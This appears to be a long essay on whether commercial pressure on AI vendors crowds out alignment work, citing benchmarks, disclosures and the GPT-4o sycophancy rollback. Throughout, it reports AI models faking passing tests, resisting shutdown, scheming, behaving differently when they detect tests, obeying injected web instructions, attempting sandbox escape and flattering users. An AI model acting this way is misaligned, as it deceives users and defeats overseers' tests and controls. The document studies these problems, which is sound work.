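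An experiment at an academic journal suggests that visibility matters. Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) paid referees, the experts who assess papers before publication, to deliver their reports on time. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

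### Conditions for diversion

The table compares the main cases. The two school trials offered rewards of similar size, with the Kenyan prizes worth about 2 to 4% of a winner's annual salary.

| Setting | Reward | Outside check on the unrewarded work | Effect on the unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing homes | Demand from families | Official citations for deficiencies | Worse in one study, no general effect on quality in another |
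| Factory workers on flat wages | About 40% of base pay | Light inspection, defects not traced to workers | More defects |
| Factory workers on piece rates | About 40% of base pay | Light inspection, defects not traced to workers | No significant change |
| Kenyan teachers | 21–43% of a month's salary for winners | Weak enforcement of attendance | No measurable change |
| Indian teachers | About 3% of annual pay | Extra tests, announced in the second year | Higher scores |

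The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, for any comparison to isolate a single cause. But together with the theory, they suggest four conditions that make diversion of effort more likely, and each can be checked for an AI vendor.

1. The two kinds of work need the same scarce input, and progress on one does little for the other. Factory workers had to divide their attention between speed and care, whereas better reading helped Indian pupils with science. For a vendor, the relevant facts are whether alignment and performance work compete for the same researchers, computers and weeks, and whether training that raises a benchmark score also improves honesty or obedience to instructions. A stable safety budget would not settle the matter, since Lu found that unreported care declined without any evident cut in resources.

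2. Nobody else monitors the unrewarded work closely enough to hold the agent responsible. The Chinese workers could expect their defects to remain anonymous, but the windscreen fitters could not. In the case of AI, one would ask whether customers, auditors or regulators can discover an alignment failure and trace it to the vendor, and what the failure then costs the vendor.

3. The reward is strong enough to change behaviour, and the agent still has room to respond. Strength alone does not determine whether the unrewarded work gets better or worse: in India, individual bonuses did more good than the weaker school-wide ones. The facts to establish are how much revenue a higher score brings and how long the vendor has faced that reward. A company that has competed on scores for years may resemble the piece-rate workers, in that a further increase in the reward changes little because the diversion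 has already happened.

4. The agent was doing some of the unrewarded work to begin with. At baseline, the factory workers made few mistakes even though nobody paid them for accuracy, so they had good work to lose. Concern for the neglected task can supply this effort without protecting it, as the nonprofit nursing homes suggest. For a vendor, this means finding out how much alignment work it does beyond what customers and the law require, and whether that amount falls when performance becomes more profitable.

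## Can buyers observe alignment?

The argument about AI vendors assumes that buyers cannot observe alignment well enough to pay for it. How true this is depends on the alignment property. Buyers may notice some failures in everyday use. Others become apparent only later or only to experts, and some are so rare that most buyers never encounter them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What a buyer needs to detect it |
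|---|---|---|
| Visible in use | A coding agent fakes a passing test | A log of the agent's actions, or a fresh test |
| Visible late or to experts | A model flatters its user or sounds too sure of itself | Independent knowledge of the right answer |
| Rare or high-stakes | An agent interferes with an attempt to shut it down | Very many runs, or a staged scenario |

### Failures that show in everyday use

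Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it rewrites the test so that it passes and reports success. A developer can catch this by running the original test, and may notice even without doing so because the software still doesn't work.

A buyer can also check whether an agent keeps to the buyer's rules. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 tests of how safely AI agents behave. One of them, ST-WebAgentBench, gives agents 375 web tasks and rules to follow, such as asking for the user's consent. On average, agents followed the rules in less than two-thirds of the tasks they completed. A company that wrote such rules could find breaches by checking a log of the agent's actions against them.

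Many buyers have no such log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information to document 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed record of actions, and six gave a summary of the agent's reasoning but no detailed record of actions. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. The finished work is a poor substitute for a log. In AgentLeak, a test of several agents working together, an auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations.

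### Errors that only time or expertise reveals

A confident wrong answer looks the same as a right one to someone who does not know the subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on law, health and other subjects that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model gives a false answer when it does not know the true one, ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models.

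Buyers can use such figures without being experts, but they need to know what each figure means. Another leaderboard measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles, and also calls the result a hallucination rate. An experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored 5.3% on that leaderboard, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82% on AA-Omniscience. A buyer who saw only the lower figure might trust the model with questions it is likely to get wrong.

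Flattery is harder to notice because the user may enjoy it and not want to check. The INTIMA test used 368 prompts from people seeking companionship to compare how four models responded. The models encouraged attachment, for example by agreeing with the user when they should not have, more often than they set boundaries. The test covers only companionship and counts undue agreement together with other behaviour, such as acting human, but it still suggests why a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan and receives only praise may not learn until a year later that the praise was wrong, and may then blame the market.

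### Failures that rarely occur

Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. A firm that gives it 500 tasks a month has a 95% chance of seeing no such failure in a given month, and would wait 20 months on average for the first one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. A vendor with 1,000 such customers could find about 50 failures a month if it kept records and searched them.

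Because such failures are rare, researchers stage situations that make them more likely. In one study in Li and colleagues' review, researchers ran more than 100,000 trials to test whether 13 models would let someone shut them down. Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials. Behaviour that a buyer might never see in ordinary work can therefore be common in the right circumstances. But the rate can depend heavily on small details of the test. In a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, removing a single tool from the agent cut the rate from 59% to 3%. A buyer whose set-up differs from the test in such a detail learns little from it about its own risk.

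*AM-Bench* (2026) put ten models through 35 staged scenarios and collected 25 responses to each. A language model judged the responses. Its verdicts on misalignment agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 105, although it often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious. Twenty-five responses are enough to reveal a common failure, but a model that misbehaves in one run out of 50 has a 60% chance of producing 25 clean responses.

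### What vendors disclose

Vendors could publish what buyers cannot see, but they publish far more about capability. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven leading models. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, and 5 of the 63 on nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and truthfulness. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

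This count understates how much testing developers do. They run internal safety tests, as Stanford HAI points out, but rarely publish results on benchmarks that would let a buyer compare one model with another. Even if developers reported results on all nine benchmarks, buyers still could not tell whether a model is aligned, because several of the benchmarks test whether it helps people who want to cause harm, and none tests whether an agent admits that it failed at a task.

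The gap between capability and safety disclosure is narrower for agents, because most developers disclose little of either. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmark results for 9 of the 30 agents and internal safety results for 5. They could document outside testing for only 3. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed any safety evaluation for only 4 of those.

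The index covered information about the agents but not about the models they run on. Almost all the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards describing how they tested the models. A buyer can read the model's card, but it does not cover the tools, memory and planning that another company has added.

Documentation is also thin on some of the properties that buyers find hardest to observe. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models for completeness. The largest shortfall was on deceptive behaviour, followed by hallucinations and child safety. These scores measure whether a document covers a subject, not the quality of the testing. A document can also mention a test but barely describe it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Meta's model card for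 Llama 4 mentions tests of whether the model could help people make certain weapons, but gives no details of the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports on chemical and biological testing and found that all of them were weak on some points, such as giving examples of the test material.

AI companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reports on social impacts had also become less frequent and less detailed, particularly on bias and environmental effects. Outside evaluators gave more detail than the developers did, so buyers don't have to rely on the vendor alone.

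Vendors differ enough for a buyer to choose a more open one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies. For information sharing, three received a B− or better and the other six a D+ or worse. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades assess companies and do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out. Different assessments can also give opposite impressions of the same company. *AI Transparency Atlas* placed xAI among the companies with the most complete documentation, while the Future of Life Institute gave it an F overall. A buyer who saw only one of these assessments would not know that they took place months apart and measured different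 things.

Capability scores are not fully transparent either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal testing systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices across the industry. Buyers therefore take some performance claims on trust, as they do alignment claims, but a buyer who doubts a coding score can soon find out whether the model writes good code.

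### How much safety benchmarks reveal

A published safety score helps buyers only if it tracks the behaviour they care about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for known risks in predefined ways. Just two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only about a third list the risks they leave out, so a buyer could easily mistake a good score on one of the others for a general assurance of safety.

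Most benchmarks also report results in a form that gives buyers little information about harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely on pass rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish minor failures from serious ones. Pass rates also don't account for how often a situation arises. In their illustration, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate, a sixfold difference despite the similar scores.

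Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety, so they cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. Only six test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Most of the others test what happens when a user, an outsider or another agent pushes the agent towards harm.

They also compared how four benchmarks ranked the same 12 models. One was AgentHarm, the test of harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in material it reads, such as a web page. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target. The table gives the unsafe scores of four of the models.

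| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The four rankings scored 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

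Some of this disagreement is less troubling than it looks, because the benchmarks test different dangers and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The benchmarks also did a poor job of distinguishing many of the models. Of the 11 models with complete results, ten tied at zero on InjecAgent, and ten scored between 4% and 20% on AgentHarm, which used only 50 tasks.

The conflict between the AgentDojo and InjecAgent results is harder to explain, because both test the same danger. Li and colleagues attribute the scores of 100% on AgentDojo to capable models following all instructions, including planted ones, yet the same three models resisted every attack in the InjecAgent sample. A buyer trying to learn whether an agent would follow malicious instructions on a web page could find a published test to support either answer.

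*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested models on 37 alignment behaviours, including several kinds of honesty, is more hopeful. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. If this holds generally, buyers could infer something about hidden behaviour from what they can easily see. Self-preservation was an exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment overall. Resistance to shutdown, which buyers are unlikely to see in ordinary use, may therefore be one of the hardest properties to infer safely. The study also tested every behaviour within one evaluation, which may have made its results more consistent than those of four separately designed benchmarks.

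### Models that recognise tests

A test result is useful to a buyer only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Suppose one model breaks its instructions in 10% of cases in real use but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, its measured failure rate is 2%. A rival that detects no tests fails 3% of the time both in tests and in real use. A buyer comparing the two test scores would choose the first model, which is more than three times as likely to fail in real use.

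The problem is distortion rather than noise, so repeating the test would only give a more precise estimate of the 2%. The measured rate could also fall between model versions just because the newer version is better at recognising tests. The vendor's internal tests have the same weakness, so even an honest vendor may publish a figure that is much too low.

Tests can also make a model look less aligned than it is. A model that takes a staged scenario for fiction might play along and behave worse than it would if it thought the situation was real. Li and colleagues cite a study in which closer oversight sometimes raised the rate of scheming by up to 25%. A buyer who knows that a model can recognise tests therefore has reason to trust its scores less, but cannot simply adjust them up or down.

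### Failures that become public

Buyers can learn about some failures even if the vendor does not disclose them. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These figures include frauds in which the AI did what the fraudster wanted, and they reflect growing use and press attention as well as model behavior.

News of a failure can spread quickly when it happens in public. In July 2025, after xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. Screenshots spread within hours, and xAI removed the messages and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Thousands of people could see the failure as it happened and knew which company was responsible. The public can't observe an agent's failures in this way when it works on a company's private files.

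Outsiders sometimes expose less visible faults. Staufer and colleagues found reports of security incidents or concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. In 2025, security researchers showed that Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. A failure that damages someone else's computer system is also harder for a vendor to hide, because the victim has its own reasons to investigate and report it.

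Whether buyers then change what they pay for matters for the multitask argument. In surveys by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of businesses without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. In each year, 8% of the organisations surveyed reported an AI incident. Companies that use AI are evidently more attentive to its risks, but these figures do not show whether they left a vendor after a failure or paid more for a safer model.

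Buyers can thus observe alignment in part, and vendors are likely to be rewarded most for it where failures are easiest to see. This could create a multitask problem within alignment. A vendor that loses customers when its agent is caught faking tests has a reason to fix that fault, and may move researchers to it from work on rare failures that no customer will notice. Fixing the visible fault might also improve hidden behaviour if the general pattern in *Pressure Reveals Character* holds. Otherwise, better-informed buyers could get agents that are more honest about their coding but no safer in an emergency.

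## Does work on alignment compete with work on performance?

The multitask argument predicts neglect of alignment only if alignment and performance are substitutes in cost, meaning that more work on one makes the other more expensive for the vendor. If they are complements, the prediction reverses. Outsiders cannot observe this effect directly, but vendors' own accounts reveal some of its causes.

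### Shared staff, computers and weeks

The case that the two kinds of work are substitutes is clearest where a company has moved people from one to the other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes a company-wide effort to harden its defences that began in early April. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

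Much of this was security work, such as reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights, so it does not measure effort on how models behave. It does show that safety work in the broad sense and product work draw on the same people. The model's cross-effect is the same in both directions, so if safety work takes engineers away from features, the reverse is also true.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its model releases. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that August on models intended for deployment while it hardened its research systems and extended monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

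Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this percentage is relative to the computing OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors, and that it varies with the workload. It is not the share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers that goes to alignment. The overhead still illustrates substitutes in cost, because a vendor that monitors its models pays more for every further training run. If a run needs 100 hours of such computing, monitoring adds about 20.

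Performance work can also make alignment harder. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn its reward by cheating. People had to judge each environment that the automatic checks flagged, and they could not keep up. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings.

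To find out what such faults can cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved to this degree before the training. A vendor that adds practice tasks quickly may therefore need more alignment work to keep its model's behaviour as good as before.

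### Work that serves both

Some work improves both performance and alignment. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful. The two tasks can be complements in cost, because a vendor that has already paid people to rate answers for helpfulness can teach the model to avoid offensive answers at little extra cost.

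Repairing practice tasks may be another example. A model probably learns little from a task it cannot solve honestly, so repairing the task may improve both the model's skill and its conduct. During Anthropic's month-long freeze, the repairs took up engineers' time but may also have made later training more productive, so the work on alignment and performance could have been both substitutes and complements.

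Multitask theory still predicts that vendors will favor work buyers can measure if buyers cannot see an agent's faults, even when alignment makes performance more valuable to them. People often argue that work on alignment increases sales enough to cover its cost because an unreliable agent does not sell, but this argument concerns what buyers value and does not show that they can see the faults.

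If buyers do notice a fault, repairing it raises measured performance, and the vendor earns something for alignment work. Suppose that in the worked example with substitutes, a unit of alignment work raises the score by k points, while a unit of measured work still raises it by one. The vendor now does alignment work until C₂ = kα instead of C₂ = 0. When it does some of both tasks, its alignment work is

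t₂ = (0.8 + (k − 0.5)α) / 0.75

At α = 1, this gives 0.40 units if k is zero, as before, and 1.33 if k is 0.7. A stronger reward increases alignment work if k is above 0.5 and reduces it if k is below 0.5. The tasks compete for the vendor's resources in both cases. The argument that unreliable agents do not sell is therefore strong for faked tests, which a developer soon discovers, but weak for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

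### How closely safety scores track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from a model's general ability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that best distinguished the models. This sum, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores, became each model's capabilities score.
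3. They calculated how closely the models' order on each safety benchmark matched their order on the capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse, and a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
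| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. A vendor could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

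The ETHICS benchmark tests a model's moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to correlate with capability than tests of behaviour are, but they advise researchers to measure the correlation each time.

These correlations compare finished models and include no data on effort, so they do not measure the cross-effect in the vendor's cost. A high correlation suggests that work on capability raises the safety score without separate alignment work. A negative one is harder to interpret, because capability training might make models more sycophantic, or the developers of the stronger models might have relied more on ratings from users who enjoy flattery. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small.

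Later work suggests that more capable models need not be more sycophantic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports methods that reduced sycophancy and nine other failures in small models while largely preserving their scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The methods may have damaged untested abilities, but the results are evidence that better behaviour need not make the product worse. A vendor would still have to spend staff time and computing power on the improvement.

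### The alignment work most at risk

If a safety property improves whenever capability does, a vendor that pursues benchmark scores will improve it anyway. A property unrelated to capability needs separate work. That work uses the same researchers and computers as performance work but does not raise the scores that buyers reward, so it should shrink first when the reward for performance rises. A property that gets worse as capability grows is at even greater risk, because the vendor must do more alignment work just to keep it from declining.

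Judging vendors by their average score on safety benchmarks can therefore be misleading. A vendor could raise its average by improving on the half of the benchmarks that track capability while neglecting resistance to jailbreaks or sycophancy.

Delaney and colleagues found some support for this pattern in 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, aimed to improve training from human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Only one paper concerned "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them. No paper covered risks from interactions between AI systems, or control, which means limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do.

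Usefulness does not fully explain the distribution of papers across topics. Interpretability, or research into a model's internal workings, accounted for 24% of the papers, although few customers buy a model because researchers can interpret it. Delaney and colleagues noted that companies can publish such work with relatively little risk, so it may be overrepresented. They also considered reputation and regulation as incentives, and expected companies to remain weakly motivated to study model organisms, interactions between systems, and designs that are safe from the start.

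Companies' priorities have changed since that count. Anthropic created a model organism in its experiment with the 80 faulty environments, and OpenAI's monitoring is a form of control. Both companies described this work after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026. Vendors may therefore put more effort into neglected work once a failure becomes public, which fits the view that they respond to what others can observe.

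### The promise of 20%

In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, which it assigned to its Superalignment team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received that amount, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz recounted that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's total budget never came close to 20%. One source complained that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year.

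The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

This is unusually direct evidence of a shortage in alignment work, and Leike's explanation matches the multitask argument. But the figures come from unnamed sources, and the reports do not show which projects received the chips instead. Other teams at OpenAI may also have used computing power for alignment. The case also shows how little a buyer can verify, since outsiders learned of the shortfall only when insiders spoke to reporters.

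### What counts of papers and staff miss

In a larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. That is about one in eight, but the total combines companies with universities, so it doesn't measure vendors' effort.

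Paper counts leave out work that companies keep private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a vendor may withhold a safety method because it also improves capability and would help competitors, so the counts may miss some complementary work. If a company stopped publishing its capability research, safety's share of its papers would rise without any change in the research itself. A paper that took one researcher a month also counts as much as one that took a large team a year.

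Staff counts have different gaps. After a wave of departures among OpenAI's safety researchers, Fortune named eight people who had left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner. He later joined Anthropic and worked on the 2026 study of automated alignment research, so his departure from OpenAI was not a loss to the field. A count of safety team members would also have missed the product engineers whom Anthropic redirected. Anthropic expects many of its safety goals to require large efforts across departments.

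Totals also do not show which safety work a vendor chooses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put safeguards on its public models but deliberately omitted or removed them while training and testing models internally. If true, this would suggest that OpenAI gave more protection to what outsiders could see than to what they could not. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Vendors also have a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards in tests, because a model's refusal to do a dangerous task does not show whether it could do it.

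The multitask argument is about how alignment work changes when performance becomes more profitable, so even a complete record of one year's alignment work would not test it.

### Growing budgets

One objection is that AI companies are growing fast enough to do more of both kinds of work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI pledged to invest "significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Such an increase is compatible with the multitask argument, which is only that a vendor does less alignment work than it would if performance earned it less.

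Suppose the vendor in the worked example grows until it can do twice as much of each kind of work before its marginal costs reach the same level. If α stays at 1, its alignment work doubles from 0.40 to 0.80 units. But a larger market may also make each extra point more profitable, which would raise α. If α rises to 1.2, alignment work reaches only 0.53 units, which is more than before the vendor grew but a third less than if α had stayed at 1. If α rises to 1.5, alignment work falls to 0.13 units, below its level before the vendor grew.

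Growth also relieves some shortages better than others. A company can buy more chips and hire more researchers, but it cannot recover the weeks it loses when a competitor releases a model first. The objection is strongest for alignment research that can proceed alongside product work, and weakest for tests that must finish before a release.

### Automated alignment research

Another objection is that AI will soon make alignment work so easy that vendors won't neglect it. Chen and colleagues tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on this work. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. It could then read the other agents' results before trying again. An evaluator rejected any method that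 significantly reduced the model's capability scores.

For all ten failures, the agents' top methods improved results on a safety benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods, unlike the researchers, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, compared with $150 for a researcher.

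In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Reducing the cost of alignment work would lead vendors to do more of it, but would not by itself make it a complement to measured work rather than a substitute. Suppose automation halves the rate at which the marginal cost of alignment work rises in the worked example, so that C₂₂ falls from 1 to 0.5. At α = 1, the vendor then does 1.20 units of alignment work instead of 0.40. But each extra unit of measured work now displaces a whole unit of alignment work instead of half a unit, because the vendor adjusts alignment work more readily when its marginal cost rises more slowly. Alignment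 work still falls to zero when α reaches 1.6.

Automation could change the sign of the cross-effect over a longer period. The agents in these experiments ran on commercial models, so a vendor that improves its product may also improve the tool it uses for next year's alignment work, which would make that work easier. But the same agents could also work on capability, and that work would compete with alignment for computing power. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain.

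The cost savings so far also apply only to failures that researchers can already measure. When the agents worked towards a single safety benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the study's best reported methods came from these attempts.

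Alignment research also includes questions that have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that people struggle to supervise work on many such questions, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers might then feel confident in a model they had failed to align. Cheap automation could also widen the gap between measured and unmeasured alignment work. A vendor could use it to improve its scores on all ten failures and still put no more effort into failures that nobody has written a test for.

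## Evidence from user ratings, benchmarks and release speed

Vendors win customers with good user ratings, high benchmark scores and early releases. This might explain why models have flattered users, guessed when they did not know the answer and cheated in tests. Such behaviour alone does not confirm the multitask argument, because a vendor may also cause it by mistake.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

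On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

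Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks carry 40% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If they carry 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery. If the clicks started with no weight and gained 20 percentage points in each of three changes, the first two would seem harmless because the honest answer would still win, but the third would make the flattering answer win.

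Even a vendor trying to avoid flattery could make this training error. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for models that are too eager to please. The error is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI put its effort in the wrong place.

### The decision to release it

OpenAI's decision to release the update fits the multitask argument better, because staff had to weigh what they could measure against what they could not.

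| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | – | OpenAI had none among its release checks |

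OpenAI explains that it went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and calls this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users in the trial preferred the update and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the update prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

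According to OpenAI's milder account, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good measurements more weight than its staff's judgement, but only the employees say that people at the company had identified the fault before the release.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this work part of its release checks. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block a release. This looks like neglect, but neither account shows that OpenAI took people off this work to improve its user ratings.

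OpenAI's choice of a replacement is stronger evidence. It returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose. OpenAI thus accepted some flattery to keep measured performance, even after users had complained, though it considered the March version more balanced than the one it withdrew.

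### Usage and well-being

Since early 2023, OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial at a company that had cared more about whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI had also hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users on their products.

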